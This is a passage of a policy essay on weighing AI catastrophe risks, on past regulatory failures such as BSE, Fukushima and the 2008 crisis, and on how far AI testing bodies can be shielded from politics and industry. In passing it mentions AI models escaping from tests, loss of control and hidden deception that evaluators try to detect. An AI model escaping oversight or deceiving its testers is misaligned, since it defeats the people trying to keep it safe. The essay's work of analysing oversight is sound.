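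Advocates of a pause can also count a loss as zero, by ignoring the lives that advanced AI would save. In the earlier invented example, it would save 50 million lives over 30 years, or about 1.7 million a year. Around 69,000 of those lives each year would be American, worth nearly $1 trillion at the official value. If the $1 trillion cost of the pause leaves them out, the true cost is almost twice as high, and the pause is justified only if the yearly chance of extinction is at least about 1 in 1,200. Of the estimates in the table, only Ord's is that high.

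Less visible choices can also have large effects. Discounting at 7%, for example, halved the benefits in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. To make rigging harder, a reviewer such as OIRA could require each analysis to state the largest loss it allows and use the same limit for disasters that AI might prevent. The analysis should also give a break-even probability for any harm it can't estimate, in the same table as the costs, and show the result with and without foreign deaths.

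### Data that would narrow the range

Better research on the value of a life would hardly improve the test, because the other inputs are far more uncertain. The Department of Transportation's range for that value in 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million, little more than a factor of two. The highest extinction estimate in the table is more than 8,000 times the lowest, and an estimate of the share of risk that a rule removes could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

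Testers could try to defeat a required safeguard, as undercover testers did at airports. Their results could replace the assumed tenth with a measured figure, at least for the kinds of attack they tried. Costs are even easier to measure. Developers already have to comply with the laws in California and Europe, and regulators could ask them how many staff hours this took and how many days it delayed each release.

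Nobody can measure the probability of an extinction that has not happened, but researchers can check which forecasters of it deserve more weight, because the same people also forecast near-term events. Researchers could then ask those with the best record how much a particular event, such as a model escaping from a test, would change their estimate of the extinction risk. If sceptics and pessimists named the same event, a legislature could make it the trigger for a stricter rule.

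Officials may also be able to avoid the hardest forecast, the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley note that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures pass a cost-benefit test on that basis alone, without any estimate for an unprecedented disease. An AI rule might be partly justified in the same way. If records showed that the $5 billion rule also prevented $4 billion a year of ordinary fraud and theft, reducing the risk of catastrophe would have to justify only the remaining $1 billion. For the catastrophe that kills 10 million people worldwide, the required yearly chance would fall from 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 14,000.

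## Whether insulated experts miss emerging catastrophes

Officials can run a break-even test only on a danger that somebody has told them about. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to insulate officials so that public fear would not set their priorities, but critics worry that this insulation would also keep out correct warnings. Official inquiries into past disasters offer some evidence on whether it would, because investigators could demand documents and find out who had known of the danger and what happened to the warning.

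### Hidden hazards

In 1991 the risk researchers Roger and Jeanne Kasperson asked why some hazards grow unnoticed until they have done serious harm. They described several kinds of these "hidden hazards". Some build up slowly across many countries, so no government feels responsible. Some fall on people with little influence. Some have knock-on effects that a standard risk assessment leaves out. Some stay hidden because people value whatever causes them, and others change a society faster than its institutions can respond.

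Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, described everyone who passes on news of a risk, including scientists and journalists, as a relay station that may strengthen or weaken the signal. They mainly wanted to explain why people react so strongly to risks that experts consider small, but their framework also covers weak reactions to risks that experts consider serious. A warning may lose force as people pass it on, or an agency may receive it intact and do nothing. Better reporting would help only in the first case.

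### BSE and the "remote" risk

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. For the first half of 1987 the agriculture ministry restricted what its scientists could say about it, and the ministry did not consult the government's chief medical officer until March 1988. The government then asked four scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger. None of them had active research experience with the family of diseases that includes BSE, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*.

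The Southwood working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans from BSE appeared remote. It based this judgement mainly on scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, which people had lived with for two centuries without apparent harm. It also warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong.

In 1989, nobody had yet fallen ill from eating beef, but this was almost no evidence that beef was safe. The human form of BSE usually takes about ten years or more to produce symptoms, so there would have been no cases yet even if beef was dangerous.

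The inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that officials had for years cited the Southwood report as if it were scientific proof, although it was a provisional opinion with a serious caveat. Ministers had believed what they told the public, but they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

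From November 1989 the government banned from human food the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, which went further than Southwood had advised. But slaughterhouses often broke the rule, and inspectors were slow to stop them. It is hard to get people to enforce a precaution strictly when the government keeps telling them there is nothing to worry about.

In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. It has since killed 178 people in Britain. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist, had called in 1990 for the slaughter of infected herds, and a committee of MPs said he seemed to have lost touch with the real world. He was right that beef could be dangerous, though he expected far more deaths than have occurred. The Scientist says ministers responded to scientific fact, not suspicion, so they ignored warnings that nobody could substantiate. Peer review could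 easily lead regulators to ignore an AI warning for the same reason.

Fear of a panic explains more of the agriculture ministry's behaviour than its conflicting responsibilities for food safety and the prosperity of farmers do. The Phillips Inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. In 2000 the government moved food safety to a separate Food Standards Agency. Just Food, a trade publication, credits the agency with giving independent advice that was missing in the early years of BSE.

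### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The main buildings of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood about 10 metres above sea level. In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake researchers warned that a large earthquake could cause a tsunami anywhere along the trench off the Pacific coast, even where none had been recorded. They estimated the chance at about 6% over 30 years for any one stretch of the trench, or roughly 1 in 500 a year.

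In 2008 a subsidiary of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant. That July, Sakae Muto, a deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to refer the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, as The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) recounts. TEPCO built no new defences while it waited and gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami more than 15 metres high flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

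A simple calculation would have favoured acting sooner. TEPCO's staff expected a sea wall to cost tens of billions of yen, and the government later put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion. At 50 billion yen, a wall would have been worth its cost if it had at least a 1-in-400 chance of preventing such an accident during the plant's life. The Japanese Supreme Court has doubted that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake. But TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight or put spare generators on higher ground.

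Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity, and knew that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had prepared no defence. The agency gave no specific instructions, kept no records of its discussions and told the public nothing, so no outsider could object. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it accepted a method for estimating tsunami heights that electricity companies had improperly influenced.

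The regulator had also told operators that they did not need to plan for a long blackout because one was unlikely, then asked them to write a report explaining why this was reasonable. The commission learned of the request only by using its legal power to demand documents. The regulator required new earthquake checks by June 2009 but let TEPCO postpone its own deadline to January 2016.

TEPCO wanted to avoid shutting down reactors and feared that new rules would weaken its position in lawsuits. NAIIC found that the company relied on a biased calculation to show that a large tsunami was unlikely, yet argued that such calculations were too uncertain to justify new defences. Any company under a cost-benefit rule could try the same two arguments.

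In a less well-known warning, another ministry pointed out in writing in February 2009 that the emergency centre 5 kilometres from the plant could not keep out radiation. The regulator took no concrete steps to fit air filters, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). Nobody disputed the warning, but the regulator had no deadline for answering it. During the accident, staff had to abandon the centre, partly because radiation inside was rising.

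The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "Made in Japan" and blamed obedience and groupism. This explanation is weak, because another Japanese company built the Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea after one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on the extra height. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely. The commission's criticism of the regulator is more reliable. *Lessons From Fukushima* compared four inquiries whose sponsors distrusted one another and found that the inquiries mostly agreed on weak oversight and poor preparation.

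Judges have disagreed about whether the 2002 warning was strong enough to require action. The Tokyo District Court held four former TEPCO executives liable for 13.3 trillion yen in 2022, but the High Court overturned the award in June 2025, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* reports that the District Court considered the earthquake assessment a credible warning, while the High Court considered it one opinion among many. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* adds that the High Court held that the tsunami was not foreseeable. A precaution needs less support than a verdict against a person, so the High Court could be right about liability even if TEPCO should have acted. Still, the judges disagreed about the warning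 even though they knew the outcome and had years to study the documents, and a regulator would have to decide much faster.

### The IMF and the central banks

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its members' economies, partly to warn them of crises. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which does not report to the IMF's management, concluded in *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) that the IMF had been overconfident in the years before the financial crisis and had not adequately warned its members. Even in the summer of 2008, weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the IMF's management thought the United States had avoided the worst. Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) quotes the evaluators' explanation, which included groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely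 to have a major crisis.

Intellectual capture here means that IMF economists deferred to the officials they were supposed to check. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* explains that their views on the United States closely followed those of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, even when the housing market was in trouble. They also missed the risks in firms that acted like banks without being regulated as banks. The Federal Reserve is among the best insulated agencies in the world, and in March 2007 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, said the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The two institutions used similar models and reached the same wrong conclusion, and each could take the other's agreement as confirmation.

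Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's own chief economist, warned in 2005 that bankers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks that could cause a disaster. He presented his paper at a conference of central bankers, several of whom attacked it, and it had little effect on how the IMF judged the American economy. Some of the IMF's staff also told the evaluators that they hesitated to criticise powerful member countries. The IMF's economists needed more insulation from the governments they assessed, as well as more exposure to people who rejected their models.

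The strongest evidence against blaming insulation alone comes from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own and few voters have heard of. From 2003, its economists William White and Claudio Borio repeatedly warned that easy credit was making the financial system fragile. They were at least as insulated as their colleagues in Washington, but they used a different theory, in which danger could grow unnoticed while inflation was low.

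The IMF's staff accepted part of the criticism. IMF (2011) lists reforms including a regular early warning exercise and compulsory assessments of the most important financial centres. It also promises frank discussion of a country's weaknesses "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public." The IMF has a good reason to keep some warnings private, because a public one could start a run on a country's banks. But a private warning does not help outsiders who might have pressed the government to respond.

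### Three cases that went differently

Frances Kelsey had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960 when she received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the drug would go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The manufacturer contacted her and her superiors about 50 times. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

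The company had no evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The drug severely harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States, where doctors had received it only for trials. Kelsey's superiors protected her from the company, so in this case insulation helped an expert stop a catastrophe. Unlike Southwood's group, she refused to treat a gap in the evidence as a sign of safety. In 1962 Congress changed the default, so a drug now needs positive approval.

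Experts also acted early on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that an international agreement to cut them would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Economists in the Reagan White House, which generally opposed regulation, agreed that the benefits far exceeded the costs, and the United States backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Cost-benefit analysis could help prevent this unprecedented disaster because chemists understood how the damage occurred and doctors knew roughly how many cancers extra ultraviolet light would cause. AI researchers have no comparable knowledge of how loss of control would occur or how much harm it would do.

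In 1976, American government health experts overreacted to swine flu. After a soldier in New Jersey died of a virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, they urged President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme that December. The virus never spread beyond the soldier's base, and the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

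Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the US government, found that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. The experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had asked whether the government could stockpile the vaccine and wait for a second outbreak before using it. His colleagues did not pursue the idea, although it would have provided most of the protection with almost none of the harm. Public alarm had very little to do with the experts' fear, so insulated experts can share an exaggerated fear as easily as a false sense of safety.

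### What weakened the warnings

The disasters had several causes, and more insulation would have reduced some and worsened others. Insulation can shield officials from pressure, from outside information or from both. Kuran and Sunstein argued only for protection from pressure.

| Cause | Clearest example | Role of insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of evidence read as evidence of safety | BSE | An error in reasoning, which lasts longer if outsiders can't challenge it |
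| Dependence on industry data and methods | Fukushima | Too little insulation from companies |
| Shared models | IMF and Federal Reserve | Too much insulation from critics |
| Duty to promote the industry | Fukushima | Too little insulation from the government's economic aims |
| Fear of causing alarm | BSE | Too little insulation from the expected public reaction |

Insulation was the main cause only of the experts' shared models. People who trained together, read one another's papers and face no penalty for ignoring outsiders can easily make the same mistake.

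The fear of causing alarm is harder to classify. British officials withheld doubts because they expected a panic, not because they were responding to one. If they had worried less about beef sales and headlines, they could have published Southwood's caveat next to his conclusion. Secrecy made matters worse by letting them keep reassuring the public for so long. A regulator therefore needs both protection from punishment for announcing bad news and a duty to announce it.

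The Japanese regulator was roughly the reverse of what Breyer wanted. The public could see almost nothing of its work, while TEPCO and the ministry had constant access. The agency was not independent, so it is misleading to call it insulated or to cite Fukushima against independent experts, as critics do. The case is still a warning for supporters of insulation, because a government that tries to create the kind of body Breyer described may end up with one like Japan's.

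### Why famous failures mislead

These cases come from inquiries into disasters, so they cannot show how often insulated experts fail. Suppose an insulated agency receives 1,000 warnings in 20 years, of which ten are true. It acts on eight of the true warnings and 20 of the false ones. A more exposed agency receives the same warnings and acts on nine of the true ones and 300 of the false ones. The exposed agency prevents one more disaster but issues 280 more needless rules, so it is the better agency only if that disaster would have done more harm than those rules. Anyone who looks only at disasters will miss this tradeoff and conclude that the exposed agency did better, since it missed one danger and the insulated agency missed two.

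A fair study would start by listing every serious warning that a group of agencies received in a given period, including those that later proved false. Researchers would rate each agency's insulation from companies, politicians and the public separately, before looking at the results. Experts who did not know the outcome would judge how good the evidence had been. The researchers would also have to wait long enough for slow harms to appear, and even five years would have been too short for BSE. Nobody seems to have done such a study across different types of danger.

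A narrower study avoids part of the problem by covering good years as well as bad. The economists Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani compared growth forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Forecasters usually missed the size of a recession until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasts were virtually identical, even though private economists lose clients if they are wrong and have no bureaucracy to protect them. Insulation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the IMF missed the crisis. This is better evidence than any single inquiry, although forecasting a recession is not quite the same as warning of a catastrophe.

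In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA analysts disputed this finding. If the result is correct, pressure to decide quickly made expert reviewers miss dangers, and more insulation from that pressure would have helped them.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied the opposite error, false alarms. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as regulatory false alarms and found that only four clearly were, including swine flu. In many of the other cases, scientists had not yet settled the question or no government had regulated, so the study doesn't prove that governments almost never overreact, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It is good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable, perhaps including some of the examples that Kuran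 and Sunstein's readers repeat.

### The same causes in AI oversight

Most of these causes are already present in AI oversight. Officials who treat passed safety tests or several quiet years as proof that AI is safe would repeat the reasoning about BSE. Officials also depend heavily on the developers, which run many of the tests and employ a large share of the people who understand the systems.

Most government bodies that test AI models belong to ministries with an interest in the industry's growth. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the department that tries to attract AI investment, and its American counterpart belongs to the Department of Commerce. This resembles the Japanese arrangement, although neither body licenses models, and the British one has published unwelcome findings about them.

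Shared assumptions could lead experts to overestimate or underestimate a danger. Many AI safety researchers have worked at the same few companies and read the same arguments, so they might agree on an exaggerated danger, as the flu experts did. Engineers who spend their careers making products work might agree in dismissing a real one. Fear of causing alarm seems weaker than it was in the BSE years, since the heads of some AI companies warn of catastrophe. That fear could grow if a large part of the stock market came to depend on confidence in AI.

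Published dissent is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but it has seldom worked by itself. Southwood published his caveat, Rajan warned a room full of central bankers, and Alexander put his question to the right committee, but none of them changed the decision. The NRC's staff also argued publicly for filtered vents and lost. Dissent is still worth publishing because outsiders can use it later and officials cannot claim that nobody warned them.

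Outside challengers are more useful when they bring new evidence or a different theory. Kelsey learned about nerve damage from a doctor in another country, and the economists in Basel looked at credit when others were watching inflation. An AI regulator could copy this by paying two teams with different methods to test the same model, and by including people who have never worked for a developer. Evaluations after a disaster are less useful. After officials handling the next animal epidemic overlooked the BSE inquiry's recommendations, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, feared that its 16 volumes would become a "£26m doorstop", Just Food reported.

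A duty to explain inaction has the best record of the three, though the evidence comes mostly from transport. The US Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, and must give reasons for any refusal. Authorities have adopted most of the board's recommendations, though this must be partly because crashes make a refusal embarrassing. In Japan, by contrast, nobody had to explain why the emergency centre still had no filters two years after a clear written warning.

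Such a duty would fill the gap in OIRA review, which examines rules but not decisions to do nothing. It would need a limit, since an AI regulator could receive thousands of warnings and spend all its time answering them. The trade judges' test of a "qualified and respected" source would exclude most of these and still admit a minority view such as Lacey's. Each reply should also state how long evidence of harm would take to appear if the warning were true. For BSE, an honest answer would have been about ten years, which would have made it much harder for ministers to say in 1990 that the absence of cases proved beef was safe.

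## Whether an AI regulator can be insulated from politics and industry

BSE and Fukushima suggest that a regulator needs protection from ministers and companies but should stay open to critics with new evidence. A legislature can write some of that protection into law, though the US Congress can write much less since June 2026, when the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Britain and the European Union have more freedom, but neither has given its AI testers full independence.

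### Terms, removal, money and reasons

A fixed term means that a new government inherits officials it did not choose. The term offers little protection if a president can end it early, so American statutes often allowed removal only for cause, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. An official with both protections could refuse an improper request without losing her job.

An agency with its own income, such as a levy on the industry, doesn't have to please whoever writes the annual budget, but it has a reason to want the industry to prosper. If the agency must publish the reasons for its decisions, officials can still be pressured, but those who give in have to invent a technical justification that outsiders can challenge.

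Independent funding may not protect a regulator if the president can dismiss its head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates American lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But the president can dismiss the bureau's director, and in February 2025 an acting director chosen by Trump declined to request the next instalment of funding.

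### What the Supreme Court decided

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He gave none of the reasons the statute allowed. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could fire her, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president and he must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC members from such firings.

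The Court classed three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house and suing in federal court. An AI regulator that licensed models and fined developers would need at least some of these powers, so Congress could not protect the regulator's members from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will. Trump had already dismissed members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, in 2025.

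The majority argued that voters need one person to blame, and that an agency insulated from the president is still exposed to politics because it becomes more dependent on Congress. The second point is a serious objection to insulation, since Kuran and Sunstein thought Congress especially vulnerable to cascades. But presidents also respond to alarm and lobbying. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to rely on nonpartisan expertise (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

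The same day, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection, by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the independence of the first national banks. Judges may look for similar founding-era precedents in future cases, it adds, but an AI regulator has none.

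The Court left a more useful opening for bodies that only investigate and report to help Congress legislate. It also did not decide whether Congress may still protect lower officials and civil servants from dismissal. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the decision invites challenges to those protections, and the law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Career staff run the government's tests of AI models, so their job security may matter more than that of agency leaders.

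### White House review and the courts

A president can also control an agency without dismissing anyone. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, a February 2025 executive order, requires independent agencies to send significant rules to OIRA before publication. Where the law permits, the White House budget office may stop them from spending money on particular activities. Each agency must have a White House liaison, and the legal opinions of the president and attorney general bind every federal employee. The order exempts monetary policy.

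OIRA could check an agency's analysis, as Kuran and Sunstein wanted, without the White House controlling the agency's spending or its reading of the law. A White House that controlled both could try to quietly end an AI testing programme whose results it disliked.

Judges have also become less willing to accept an agency's view of its own powers. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what such statutes mean. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024) sees the decision as part of a wider effort by the Court to limit what agencies can do about health, safety and the environment.

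The case concerned observers on herring boats, whose role closely resembles that of the evaluators some people want to place inside AI companies. The fisheries agency made boat owners pay up to $710 a day for the observers, which it estimated could reduce an owner's returns by up to 20%. The statute allowed observers but did not expressly require these owners to pay for them. An agency that charged AI developers for evaluators would face the same objection unless Congress had clearly authorised the charge.

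Any AI statute is likely to be ambiguous, because the technology changes faster than Congress amends laws. But *Loper Bright* also restrains the White House. If a statute plainly requires an agency to test models and publish the results, judges need not accept a strained reading that removes the duty. Precise drafting has therefore become one of the better ways for Congress to insulate a regulator.

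### The bodies that exist

Four bodies have a prominent part in overseeing advanced AI, and only the European one can compel developers to do anything.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Budget | Powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department, with White House intervention | $10 million a year | None | Voluntary agreements |
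| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | Six to eight times CAISI's | None | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Part of the Commission's | Can demand documents, restrict models and seek fines | Legal right to test |
| US Super Intelligence Force | President | Led by officials of existing agencies | None of its own | None of its own |

CAISI has had good access to companies' models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. Its political position is much weaker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly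 out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new presidential order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November, "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in the centre's name, and the centre had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the White House will bring more money and attention.

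Even before that, good testing did not give CAISI much say. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but Transformer reports that presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision and that the evaluations had little influence. Some national security findings have to stay secret, which is a reason to withhold details of an attack but not to withhold every assessment. The government also finished a voluntary framework for testing in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

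Britain's institute has no regulatory powers either, yet it has more influence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on recent models list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. That role gets the institute's warnings heard, but an adviser who helps set policy may find it awkward to publish evidence against that policy.

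The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents, run its own tests on a general-purpose model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission must consider the alert but doesn't have to act on it.

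The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is not designed to be insulated from politics. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice-president and the treasury secretary as members. The chairman of the FTC is also a member, though previous chairmen could have refused to join a president's task force without risking their jobs.

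The force works through the president and across the whole government, as Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review would have. It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, and it will examine how companies report breaches and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). But its first task is to keep America in the lead. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", as AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A group with that purpose will find it hard to recommend a rule that slows American developers, even when there is strong evidence for it.

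### Dependence on the companies

A regulator protected from politicians could still depend on the industry. Many of the experts it needs work for the companies, which can pay them several times a government salary. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Excluding such people would leave a regulator unable to judge what developers told it. It is better to hire them, make them sell their shares and delay their return to the industry.

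A regulator also needs computing power. Public machines such as Britain's Isambard-AI are useful for research and for testing open models, but not much use for testing a closed model, which usually runs on the developer's own computers. The developer may then be able to record every question the testers ask and learn what they are looking for.

The most serious problem is relying on companies for information, because a company that grants access voluntarily can choose which version of a model to share and when, and can withdraw access from a tester who embarrasses it. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. It may want a competent tester that the public will trust, or it may prefer a small office it already knows to security officials who could delay its products. Either motive could explain the lobbying, so industry support doesn't prove that the companies have captured CAISI.

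Companies can also appeal directly to the president. AFP reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most AI developers use, still advises Trump on AI. Even a regulator with perfect conflict-of-interest rules could lose an argument to an adviser they don't cover.

### Evaluators, auditors and compulsory reports

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, reads internal test results and talks to engineers before a product is finished. The company's managers and lawyers would have less chance to soften a worrying result, since it would no longer have to pass through them. This arrangement also exposes the evaluator to years of friendly contact with the people she is judging.

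Before the 2008 crisis, American bank supervisors had staff working inside the largest banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York later asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its failures, and he found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him that capture set in within three weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at power plants, but it moves them after at most seven years. An AI evaluator should probably rotate much sooner and should be able to send findings to the regulator without the company's approval.

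Letting a company's own employees do the regulator's work is riskier still. The American aviation regulator authorised Boeing staff to do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered reported potential undue pressure.

Licensed auditors come from outside, but they have a reason to please whoever hires them. Esther Duflo and three fellow economists tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The evidence is unusually good because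 the factories were selected at random. An AI regulator could adopt all three changes, although repeating a test for hidden deception is much harder than repeating a smoke measurement.

When reporting is compulsory, the regulator's access doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. But the company still writes the report, so the regulator needs penalties for false statements, occasional inspections and protection for employees who contradict the company's account. In the United States, after *Slaughter*, whoever enforces the reporting duty against private companies must answer to the president.

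### Whether formal independence changes decisions

The best-known evidence comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without clearly slower growth. Adam Posen objected that a financial industry opposed to inflation could cause both the independence and the low inflation. Other researchers found that in developing countries the wording of the law predicted inflation poorly, and that how often governments replaced their central bank governors was a better predictor. Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, whom he could not simply dismiss, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election.

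An AI regulator's independence would also be harder to defend than a central bank's, and easier to abuse, because its results would be harder to judge. Politicians can leave a central bank alone and still judge it by the inflation rate, which everybody can see, but nobody can observe how much a regulator has reduced the chance of losing control of an AI system.

Research on ordinary regulators is mixed. Martino Maggetti compared several European agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop later found, in a larger sample, that legal protection did increase independence in practice. The two results are compatible if the law helps on average but a determined government or industry can often evade it.

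A legally independent investigator can still depend on the industry it investigates. The National Transportation Safety Board invites manufacturers and airlines to take part in its investigations because they know the equipment, though it excludes their lawyers and insurers. A RAND study that the board commissioned warned that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and recommended using more outside experts. An AI investigator would also need help from the developer's engineers.

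### What each government can still do

The European Union has the strongest position. Its treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the AI Act gives the Commission access that developers cannot withdraw. But the Commission also wants to promote European AI, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. Creating a fully independent agency would be difficult because, since the 1958 case *Meroni*, EU judges have restricted how much discretion the Commission can give agencies. The EU could more easily let a separate body run the tests and publish the results while the Commission decided on penalties. It could also give the scientific panel's members a single long term. They now serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, so a member who wants to stay has some reason to avoid issuing unwelcome alerts.

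Britain's Parliament could create an AI regulator with fixed terms for its leaders, removal only for cause, a levy on developers and a right to test models. It has done none of this for the AI Security Institute, which ministers could reorganise or close without a new law. A statute would help protect a regulator but would not guarantee its independence. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the chairman of the independent competition authority because they wanted it to do more for economic growth, and the interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business.

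In the United States, Congress can probably no longer protect the leaders of a federal AI regulator with real powers from dismissal by the president. It can still prescribe tests in detail, require the agency to publish its reasons, and require Senate approval of the agency's leaders. The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorums and supermajority votes. For example, if a five-member board needed four members present to relax a safety rule, a president who fired two opponents would leave only three, and the rule would stay in force. The quorum should apply only to relaxing rules, because otherwise the same dismissals would stop the board from responding to a new danger.

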